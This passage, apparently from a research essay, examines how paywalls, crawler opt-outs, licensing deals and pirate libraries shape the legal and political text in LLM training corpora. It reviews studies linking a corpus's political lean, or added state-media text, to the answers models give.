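But each kind of document also reflects the standpoint of the institution that wrote it. An agency that proposes a rule explains why the rule is necessary and why it has the power to make it. Thousands of these documents present rule-making by regulators as normal, so a model trained on them might describe the bill as a disruption. A corpus with more court decisions striking down agency rules might have the opposite effect. The label "official" hides this difference between the two corpora, and how much each institution publishes would help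 determine which standpoint is more common in the training data.

The age of legal texts may also skew what models learn. From 1984 until 2024, American courts generally accepted a regulator's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Four decades of decisions applying it remain in the public domain, with no notice in the opinions that the law has changed. A model trained on the 2024 decision could still describe deference as the default, because so much more of its training text was written when it was.

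Henderson and colleagues raise a different concern about the neutrality of legal text, which is implicit bias. Professional rules in most English-speaking countries discourage judges and lawyers from using openly racist language, so most slurs in modern legal documents are probably quotations. The rules do much less to prevent implicit bias, which other researchers have documented in legal writing and which some laws contain. Some lawyers feel obliged to use stereotypes when that might help a client, for example in immigration cases. Elected officials, whose speeches also appear in the Pile of Law, are not bound by these rules. Henderson and colleagues couldn't measure how common such bias is in the corpus.

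A corpus of official text seems likely to be more institutional than partisan, and to tend to treat existing powers and procedures as the starting point. The perplexity results can't confirm this hypothesis about stance.

### Whether legal knowledge follows the text

Better access to legal text seems to improve models' legal skills. Niklaus and colleagues started with the weights of XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, and trained new models on MultiLegalPile. Their 24 single-language models beat XLM-R on legal tasks in 21 languages. These were small models that sort documents and pick out names, so the result is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would explain Greek or Romanian law. Each also specialised in one language, which makes it hard to credit the improvement to the legal text alone.

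*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, tested GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that generation on questions about American federal cases. The models invented answers least often for Supreme Court cases and most often for district court cases, the lowest of the three levels tested. They also did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones.

Copyright can't explain that pattern, because federal court decisions are in the public domain at every level. Repetition is a more likely explanation. Later judges, journalists and scholars discuss a famous Supreme Court ruling thousands of times, while a district court's decision may appear in a corpus once. Opening up more court records would make more decisions available for training, but it wouldn't add the discussion that seems to help models learn a case. Current models are far stronger than the ones in that test and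 may have learned many more lower-court cases, but people still write about those cases less often than about famous Supreme Court rulings.

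## How closed text gets in anyway, and what stands in for it

Much of the writing about court decisions is closed, but some closed text leaks into corpora anyway, and the content of text that stays out can still get in through someone else's summary. Leaks weaken the second link in the chain, from unequal barriers to a changed corpus. They also skew the corpus, because some publishers' text gets through more easily than others'.

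### Old crawls and leaky paywalls

Opting out does not remove text from earlier crawls. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) explains that the foundation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks it to remove pages, it leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

Common Crawl wrote this in reply to an investigation by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* in November 2025. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes the investigation at length. Reisner estimated that the archives hold millions of news articles, including many from outlets that normally charge, such as *The Economist*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. CCBot gets the articles without logging in because many news sites hide them only with a script,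 which CCBot never runs. One Slashdot commenter suggested that publishers may tolerate this because they want search engines to index the full text.

Reisner also accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers. Searching its index for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain the newspaper's articles. The foundation denies lying and says the result reflects how it generates its indices, not what it stores. It also denies going behind paywalls.

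Much of this dispute is about what counts as a paywall. Common Crawl's point is that it doesn't log in or evade restrictions, while Reisner's is that the archive contains text readers normally pay for. Common Crawl's own account supports Reisner on removal, since the old files keep the text. But his "millions" is an estimate, and a developer may still filter out an article that is in the archive.

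Closed news articles probably get into training data more readily than closed scholarship. Pooley (2024) observes in *Large Language Publishing* that the big academic publishers keep a large share of scholarship behind paywalls, where crawlers can't collect much of it.

Common Crawl is picking up less closed text from new articles. Reisner reported that the top thousand websites had come to block its crawler, CCBot, more widely than any other. A corpus built from Common Crawl may therefore contain better reporting on the political disputes of 2015 than on those of 2026.

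Copies on other sites get around both paywalls and robots.txt, because each applies only to the site that uses it. Slashdot linked to a copy of Reisner's article on MSN, and even a filtered corpus can contain news that other sites have republished. A closed law article may likewise be available as a draft on its author's university page.

### Pirate libraries and the courts

Pirate libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen) offer books and articles without the copyright holders' permission. A developer that downloads such a library can train on legal treatises that web crawlers can't reach.

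In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. The same month, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the record contained no evidence of market harm, so authors with better evidence might still win a similar case.

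Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, adds that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. Deleting files doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

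These outcomes make piracy expensive, but developers can still obtain closed books. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys a treatise and trains on it is much safer legally than one that downloads it from LibGen. But other courts don't have to follow either ruling.

For news, American law is unsettled. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties in the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on news articles and books is fair use. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works.

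OpenAI and Microsoft argue that the models learn from the works without reproducing them. The news publishers reply that they never gave an implied licence, citing their terms of use and their blocking of bots, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). By late November, the written arguments were complete but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

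If OpenAI wins, American publishers may have few legal ways to enforce an opt-out from training, apart from any contract claims. If the publishers win, developers may need licences even for articles on sites that never opted out.

According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it scraped their sites in breach of the sites' terms and got around technical protections. A ruling for the publishers could make it riskier to collect articles through leaky paywalls.

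### Testing a model on paywalled books

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer it from how a model behaves. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) did this with 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher that had no licensing deal with OpenAI. The publisher lets anyone read the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, and charges for the rest.

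The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase passages of about 120 words three times each, then asked an OpenAI model to pick the original from the four versions. They repeated each question with the versions in all 24 possible orders so that a bias toward the first answer couldn't affect the result.

Random guessing would give 25% correct answers. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended, because it is good at telling human writing from a paraphrase. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model saw a book in training, so the researchers compared its scores on books from before the cut-off, which it might have seen, with its scores on later books, which it should not have seen.

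They measured the difference with a statistic called AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen older book has a higher average score than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two groups, and 1.0 means every older book scores higher than every newer one.

| Model | AUROC on paywalled text (95% interval) | AUROC on free previews (95% interval) |
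|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

The result for GPT-4o is based on 19 older and 5 newer books, which make 95 pairs of one older and one newer book. The older book scored higher in about 78 of those pairs, or about 82%. This does not mean that GPT-4o trained on 82% of the books.

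With only five newer books, one unusual title could affect the score a lot. But the score stayed between 0.79 and 0.87 when the researchers left out each book in turn, and when they shuffled the "older" and "newer" labels at random, only 1.4% of the shuffles scored as high as the real data. Two of the newer books also had draft chapters online before the cut-off, which would tend to make the measured difference too small. GPT-4o therefore probably recognised some of the older books.

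The experiment is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o knew paywalled text better than free text. The free previews are mostly chapter openings, which read differently from the rest of a book. When the researchers compared passages on either side of the paywall, the last free passage in each chapter scored 0.80 and the first paywalled one scored 0.74, and the difference was not statistically significant.

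The test also cannot show how the text got in. LibGen had all the books, but GPT-4o could have learned passages from quotations on the web or from text that users pasted into ChatGPT. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, heads the publisher, which has an interest in being paid for training data.

All the books cover technology or business, so the study is only indirect evidence about closed legal writing. The same quiz would be harder to run on legal treatises because publishers often keep most of the text when they update one, so a model may have seen much of a new edition in an old one. Rosenblat and colleagues tried to exclude second editions for this reason.

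### Licences favour large catalogues

Some closed text enters training under licence from its publisher. Pooley reports that Microsoft agreed to pay the academic publisher Taylor & Francis an initial $10 million, with further payments until 2027. Taylor & Francis's parent company reported more than $75 million in 2024 revenue from licensing specialist content. Wiley made deals with two unnamed technology companies for a reported $45 million. Both publishers have many titles in law and politics, so these deals may well have added closed policy research to some corpora.

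Pooley reports that neither publisher notified the authors. Scholars who object may have few alternatives, since a handful of commercial publishers dominate the market, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026).

Negotiating a licence takes time and lawyers, so developers have good reason to start with the largest catalogues. Suppose 100 closed articles discuss the imagined bill on regulators' powers, 70 from large publishers and 30 from small learned societies. A developer that licenses only the large catalogues gets the 70 articles from large publishers and none of the societies' 30. This changes the balance of argument only if the societies' articles tend to take a different side. Pooley describes efforts by the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells permissions for publishers, to build collective licences.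 These could make it easier to include small publishers.

Licensing also gives wealthier developers access to more text. Microsoft can pay for the full text of paywalled articles, while many start-ups that build research tools use Semantic Scholar, a free database that leaves it out. These start-ups have to work from open scholarship and abstracts.

News deals have a similar effect. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, have allowed OpenAI's crawlers while refusing other popular ones. An OpenAI model might learn about the bill from the *Journal*'s reporting and editorials, while a competitor that respects the refusals learns about it from other papers. The *Journal* and the *Post* have conservative editorial pages, but *Le Monde* does not, so it isn't clear which way this tilts OpenAI's models. Any tilt would depend on how heavily OpenAI weights those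 papers in training, which it doesn't disclose.

Some owners keep their text for their own products. Pooley reports that Elsevier forbids AI training on its content and that its sister company LexisNexis, a major legal database, told customers not to feed its material to language models. Mills reports that Thomson Reuters uses its Westlaw headnotes to train its own AI products. General-purpose models may therefore get political science journals through licences but still lack the reference works that practising lawyers rely on.

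The courts could increase large publishers' advantage. The Third Circuit's decision against Ross Intelligence was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Mills explains that the court treated harm to the market for training licences as a reason to reject fair use, even though that market was still developing. On this reasoning, each new licensing deal could help publishers show that a market exists and that other developers should pay too.

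In the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, argues that robust licensing markets for AI training exist. The law professor Matthew Sag replies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing at internet scale is impossible. Both could be right, because a market may work for large catalogues and fail for millions of blogs and small journals. If courts required licences for everything, developers would probably lose most of the small sources, except those whose owners give their work away.

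### Summaries and advocacy in place of closed research

A model without access to a closed text can still learn about it from free accounts. For example, *The Atlantic* charges for its articles, including Reisner's investigation, but Slashdot quotes Reisner's explanation of how the crawler gets past a paywall. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* repeats Reisner's main accusation. MediaPost quotes the president of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, who accuses Common Crawl of "blatantly taking our content". The foundation's denial is free to read on its own blog. A model trained on these pages would learn both positions, but much of the text would come from parties to the dispute.

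Summaries also tend to lose qualifications. In April 2025, the abstract of the O'Reilly study gave GPT-4o's score as 82% with no margin of error, and Rosenblat and colleagues added the wide interval in a later version. The headline on Mills's article is that licensing markets defeated fair use for AI training, but Mills explains in the text how narrow the ruling was. A model can learn the details of that ruling from the court's free opinion, but it may have only the headline claim of a paywalled law article.

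Different substitutes probably leave out different things. A university's press release is meant to attract attention, so it may omit a study's limitations. A law firm writes for clients and is likely to dwell on what a new rule will cost them. Wikipedia's rules require a neutral account, but its volunteers can summarise only what they can read. Think tanks and campaign groups choose research that supports their case. These are inferences from the writers' incentives rather than measurements of what they write.

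Accurate summaries can still produce a skewed corpus if one side publicises more research than the other. Suppose a share *b* of the closed articles on the bill support it. Supporters summarise a fraction *p* of the favourable articles on free websites, and opponents summarise a fraction *q* of the unfavourable ones. The favourable share of the summaries is then:

*bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

If the articles are evenly split on the bill, but supporters summarise 60% of theirs and opponents only 30%, two thirds of the summaries favour it. If both sides summarise the same fraction, the summaries have the same balance as the research. So even if closed scholarship tilts models toward advocacy, the tilt favours one policy only if one side publishes more or gets more of its text into the corpus.

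Corpus audits test only part of this. The 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues puts organisation and personal sites in one category, which is too broad to isolate advocacy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti come closer by tracking sites with partisan audiences in FineWeb, but those sites seem to include universities, unions and churches as well as campaign groups.

Neither audit counts think tanks, campaign groups or law firms separately, or examines how their pages present closed research. There is good evidence that sites with partisan audiences block crawlers less often, and some evidence that these sites' share of one corpus has grown. It is an inference that advocacy groups' accounts are replacing closed scholarship in training data, and a further inference that those accounts favour one side overall.

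Court filings are a partial exception, because both sides of a case attract supporters who file briefs. Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties in the OpenAI litigation. Going by the docket links in Hendrix's article, the organisations he lists as taking a side filed ten briefs for the publishers and authors and nine for OpenAI and Microsoft. The briefs are free on CourtListener, whose operator already supplies openly licensed corpora. On this dispute, a corpus of court filings could contain much advocacy and still be fairly balanced. A bill before a legislature may attract much more writing from one side than the other.

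Researchers could fairly easily measure how much advocacy is in training data. C4 and FineWeb are public and record each page's address, so they could match the addresses against a directory of think tanks and campaign groups and add up the tokens. Measuring how free summaries frame paywalled articles would take more work, because someone with a subscription would have to compare a sample of the summaries with the originals.

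## Whether models take on the leanings of their training text

Paywalls and opt-outs may leave a corpus with more advocacy and less journalism, but this affects users only if it changes the model's answers. Most research on how a corpus affects answers compares existing corpora with existing models. Feng, Park and colleagues began this research with *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They found that pretrained models have political leanings that reinforce the polarisation in their training text, and that these leanings carried over into hate speech and misinformation detectors built on the models.

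Later studies have measured the leanings of whole corpora, and a few have added text to a model's training and recorded how its answers changed. They are evidence that the mix of training text can affect a model's answers. But none has tested the effect of adding or removing a paywall or opt-out, so they can't show that these barriers have changed any model's answers.

### The lean of open corpora

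Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues report the most detailed measurements in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose three models whose training corpora are public and don't overlap. Pythia was trained on the Pile, Falcon 2 on RefinedWeb, and OLMo 3 on Dolma 3 and then on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered set.

The researchers drew about 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other corpora. They left out code and mathematics and then discarded anything not in English. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covers both centrist and non-political text.

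| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | End of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

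Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere. The post-training data contain less politics than the pretraining corpora, but what they contain leans much further left.

The labels contain many errors. On 2,923 news articles that people had rated, the two models together missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones. Correcting for those misses alone would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25.

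They also assigned a lean to 14% of the neutral articles. Ordinary web pages must be easier to label than news, since only 6% of Dolma 3 received a political label. But when nearly all documents are neutral, even a low rate of false positives could account for much of that 6%.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from the 94 most visited American news outlets of 2019. In the three corpora that record web addresses, between 80% and 86% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning. A corpus that took the same number of documents from every outlet would already have 79% from left-leaning ones. An outlet counts as left-leaning if it publishes more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, however many neutral ones it publishes.

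A separate team found a similar lean in C4. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by You, Lee and colleagues, used language models playing different personas to judge C4 text on 15 political topics. The text leaned clearly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics.

The economic result is hard to reconcile with the figures for RefinedWeb, where Ceron and colleagues found almost three documents against free-market policies for every one in favour. The two teams studied different corpora and gave their language models different instructions, and either difference could explain the gap.

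Opt-outs can't have caused the leftward lean in C4, the Pile or RefinedWeb, because all three predate the wave of opt-outs that began in mid-2023. Dolma 3 is newer and leans less to the left, although differences in filtering may explain that.

### How little eight policy issues can prove

To compare corpora with models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues, including environmental protection, migration and the welfare state. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* documents oppose it, the corpus's stance is:

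(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. In the same sample, 234 documents supported restricting migration and 280 opposed it, for a stance of −0.09.

The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement in six forms, paired each form with 12 instructions and repeated every prompt 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

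The stances of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The average covers only three model families, because five of the seven pairs of models and training data involve versions of OLMo 3.

| Model and training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (pretrained only) and Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
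| Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia and the Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The intervals are wide because each correlation uses only eight data points. Pythia's result isn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

The wording of the issues could also produce most of the correlation. Left-leaning text tends to support four of the policies as worded, such as environmental protection, and to oppose the other four, such as limits on migration. Two sources that lean left on everything will therefore both score positive on the first four and negative on the rest.

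If a corpus and a model both leaned left on all eight issues, but the strength of each lean was chosen independently at random between 0.2 and 0.8, their correlation would typically be about 0.89. A correlation of 0.88 may therefore show little more than that both lean left.

The corpora are also too similar to tell which one shaped a model. Their stances have an average correlation of 0.96. Given the figures for Dolma 3, pretrained OLMo 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.75 with the Pile, which it never trained on. And because correlation doesn't measure overall strength, a model could lean twice as far left as its corpus and still have a correlation of 1 with it.

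Some evidence points to a closer link. Law and order is the issue with the weakest stance in most of the training data and the one on which most of the models show the least preference. But Ceron and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that changing the data would change the model.

### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to legal writing, has more points to compare. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Political scientists had already asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case in plain language. When asked whether states could ban in-person religious services during the pandemic, 53.6% of respondents sided with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

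Xu and colleagues searched five corpora for documents about each case. For a case challenging lethal injection, they used keywords such as "capital punishment" and the names of the parties, and found 206 documents in Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly for it). The researchers used the average rating as the corpus's position on the case. On 80 documents that people also rated, the human and machine rankings had a correlation of 0.68, so the model's ratings are usable but noisy.

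The researchers then asked eight models the survey questions, 30 times per case. For two versions of the original OLMo, the answers had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the positions in Dolma, their actual training corpus. Dolma's position on each case thus statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in one version's answers and two fifths in the other's.

Most models showed no significant correlation with public opinion, whether among all respondents, Democrats or Republicans. The two exceptions were Llama 3 70B and an older model, T0. Llama 3 70B correlated with Democrats' opinions (0.48) about as strongly as with a publicly available approximation of its training corpus (0.53), while T0 correlated only with the opinions of the public as a whole.

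This study is more informative than the one with eight issues because the models' answers mostly didn't resemble those of Democratic voters. They should have if a general leftward lean were all that a model shared with its corpus. The weak match suggests that models pick up something more specific about how people write about particular cases.

It is less clear that models pick up their leanings from one particular corpus. GPT-4o's leanings also correlated significantly with those of Dolma and two other corpora, although OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data. The method may also inflate the match. Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested, so any habits of interpretation that language models share would affect both the ratings and the test results.

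The ratings also combine every document found on a case, so they can't show whether a corpus's leaning on the death penalty came from newspapers, law professors or campaigners. Someone studying paywalls and opt-outs would need to know that.

### Free state media as a test case

In 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues went further in *State media control influences large language models* by changing what a model trained on. They studied government influence, but theirs is the closest tested case of a source that has an agenda and gains from being free to read. State-owned outlets want to persuade and don't depend on subscriptions, so they often have no paywall. Independent newspapers need subscription income, and some are suing AI companies for using their work. A campaign group's free briefing and a subscription law review differ in a similar way.

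China was their main case. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for long passages that shared wording with these articles.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

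Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had reproduced most of the text, so a developer who removed official domains would miss most of it. Free text spreads this way more easily than subscription text.

This is direct evidence about one open corpus, but commercial developers don't publish theirs. Waight and colleagues therefore gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and asked for the rest. The models produced a near copy for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, but this doesn't show that they affected the opinions the models express.

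#### Adding state media to a model's training

The causal evidence comes from an experiment on Llama 2 13B, a model that had seen very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates
- general web pages, without any state-coordinated text

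Each version then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked every version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether the version's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a version without the extra pretraining.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also increased favourability, but by less. The version trained on 64,000 general web pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

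Because the rest of the procedure was the same, the differences between the three versions must come from the added text. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.1. The experiment shows that changing the pretraining text can change a model's political answers, even when later training is identical.

The experiment is less informative about the size of the effect in a commercial model. The added articles were the last pretraining text the model saw, and later text tends to have more influence. They also made up all of the additional pretraining, whereas a developer would mix them with billions of other pages. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset them.

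#### Asking commercial models in two languages

If state media influence commercial models in the same way, the models should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which language each came from.

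They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. In a broader test with a language model as the judge, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results.

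These models date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation test and the language comparisons with the newest models at the time of publication. They found the same patterns and report the results on a companion website.

The comparison shows that the language of a question changes the answer, but it does not show why. Chinese writers outside state control may also describe China more favourably than English writers do, and developers may post-train their models differently in each language.

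The final comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries where the press was less free, commercial models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so those languages don't simply produce more favourable answers about every government. But the result is a correlation, and countries with different levels of press freedom also differ in many other ways.

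Lim and Röttger (2026) provide a partial independent check in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They found that the language of the prompt mattered most for bias on issues related to China. On American governance and foreign policy, the country where a model was made predicted its bias better than prompt language did. The language of the training text therefore explains bias better on some subjects than on others.

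### How much post-training adds

A model's country of origin could affect its leanings through its training text or through choices its developer made later. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing seven models before and after post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.

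Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China when asked in English, although it had trained mainly on Chinese text. Five of the other six pretrained models were also near neutral. After post-training, Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. If either direction were equally likely, a result at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. The models were also small, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a forced choice between two countries may miss a preference that a pretrained model would express in ordinary writing.

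Their figures also give some evidence that pretraining text influences models. All seven pretrained models favoured China slightly more in Chinese than in English, with the odds rising by 6% to 125%, although one of them, Mistral, rarely gave a valid answer. Waight and colleagues' account predicts a shift in this direction, and the shift appeared before any post-training.

The two studies are therefore compatible. The Llama experiment showed that pretraining text can tilt a model, and post-training can add a much larger tilt or mask the first one. In Qwen, nearly all of the preference visible in English appeared after pretraining.

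The same may be true of the leftward lean. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites work by Faulborn and colleagues in which pretrained models were often fairly neutral, while models trained to follow instructions leaned further left on economics and culture. OLMo 3's post-training data has four to six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, which would push in that direction. But Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between their models' positions on court cases and the post-training data.

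Other kinds of bias also grow after pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which isn't specifically about politics, reports that its overall measure of bias rose from 17.8% in a pretrained model to 51.5% after the last stage of post-training.

### Independent broadcasters leave the English crawls

The Llama experiment shows how extra state media can affect a model, but not whether barriers have increased state media's share of real corpora. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on that question in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and took ratings of each outlet's independence from the State Media Monitor database.

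"State media" here includes both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

Controlled outlets' share of pages rose in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers opting out of crawling.

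State media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Combining these figures with the shares above gives the approximate number of pages per 10,000:

| Type of state media | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22 | 1 |
| Controlled | 14 | 18 |

Controlled outlets thus came to dominate the crawls mostly because independent ones disappeared from them. Unequal barriers should have this effect, and the change is large enough to be some of the clearest evidence for the second link in the chain, that barriers change what the corpus contains.

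The cause is still inferred from page counts, and Li and colleagues note that changes in what Common Crawl collects could also affect the trend. A stronger test would be to compare the dates when the outlets changed their robots.txt files with the dates of the missing pages.

Another problem is that the study applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year. The US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, moved from independent to controlled only in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%. The controlled group also includes Al Jazeera and South Africa's state broadcaster, so its larger share doesn't mean that the crawls contain mainly Russian and Chinese propaganda.

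It is unknown whether 18 pages in 10,000 can affect a model's answers. On most subjects, other English pages would far outnumber them. They might matter more for questions about a small country's government if its state broadcaster supplies much of the English reporting on the country.

### Applying the results to paywalls and opt-outs

The case that paywalls and opt-outs affect models' answers about law and policy combines findings from different studies. Opt-outs appear to have removed independent sources from one corpus, and adding state media to the training text changed one model's answers. Nobody has shown both that paywalls or opt-outs changed a model's training text and that this change altered the model's answers.

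The two changes also differ greatly in size. The Llama experiment used a single kind of text for all of its extra pretraining, while FineWeb's share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose by about three percentage points between 2020 and 2025. No study has measured how a shift that small affects models' answers, and scaling down the Llama result would mean assuming that the effect is proportional to the size of the shift.

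Opt-outs are also a poor explanation for a leftward lean. Sites near the political centre are the most likely to block crawlers, so blocking raises the share of text from both left-leaning and right-leaning sites. The ratio of left to right text changes only if one side withdraws a larger fraction of its text than the other.

RefinedWeb has 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If sites blocked crawlers at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found when they classified sites by audience, that ratio would be 2.26. At the rates they found using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, it would fall to about 1.90, because left-leaning outlets block more often than right-leaning ones by that measure. Opt-outs should therefore leave the leftward lean nearly unchanged or reduce it.

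Paywalls fit the timing better, since many are older than these corpora. But they could produce a leftward lean only if the text behind them leans further right than the text outside, and nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

A left-right scale could also miss the most likely effects on legal answers, such as a summary of the imagined bill that omits the professor's argument or treats the regulator's current role as the default. None of the eight policy issues concerns which public body should have the power to decide. Some Supreme Court cases do, so Xu and colleagues' method could be adapted to test for such effects if researchers sorted the documents by publisher.

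Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a critical mass of text on a subject, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. They also found signs, in a small study of vaccine schedules, that public health bodies can influence models, so the mechanism isn't limited to propaganda.

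A think tank writing in English about a widely debated bill meets few of these conditions. It may repeat its main phrases, but its writing competes with a great deal of other English text, including free material from its opponents. A coalition of groups that publish the same talking points on hundreds of sites would come closer to meeting them, especially on a technical bill that newspapers ignore.

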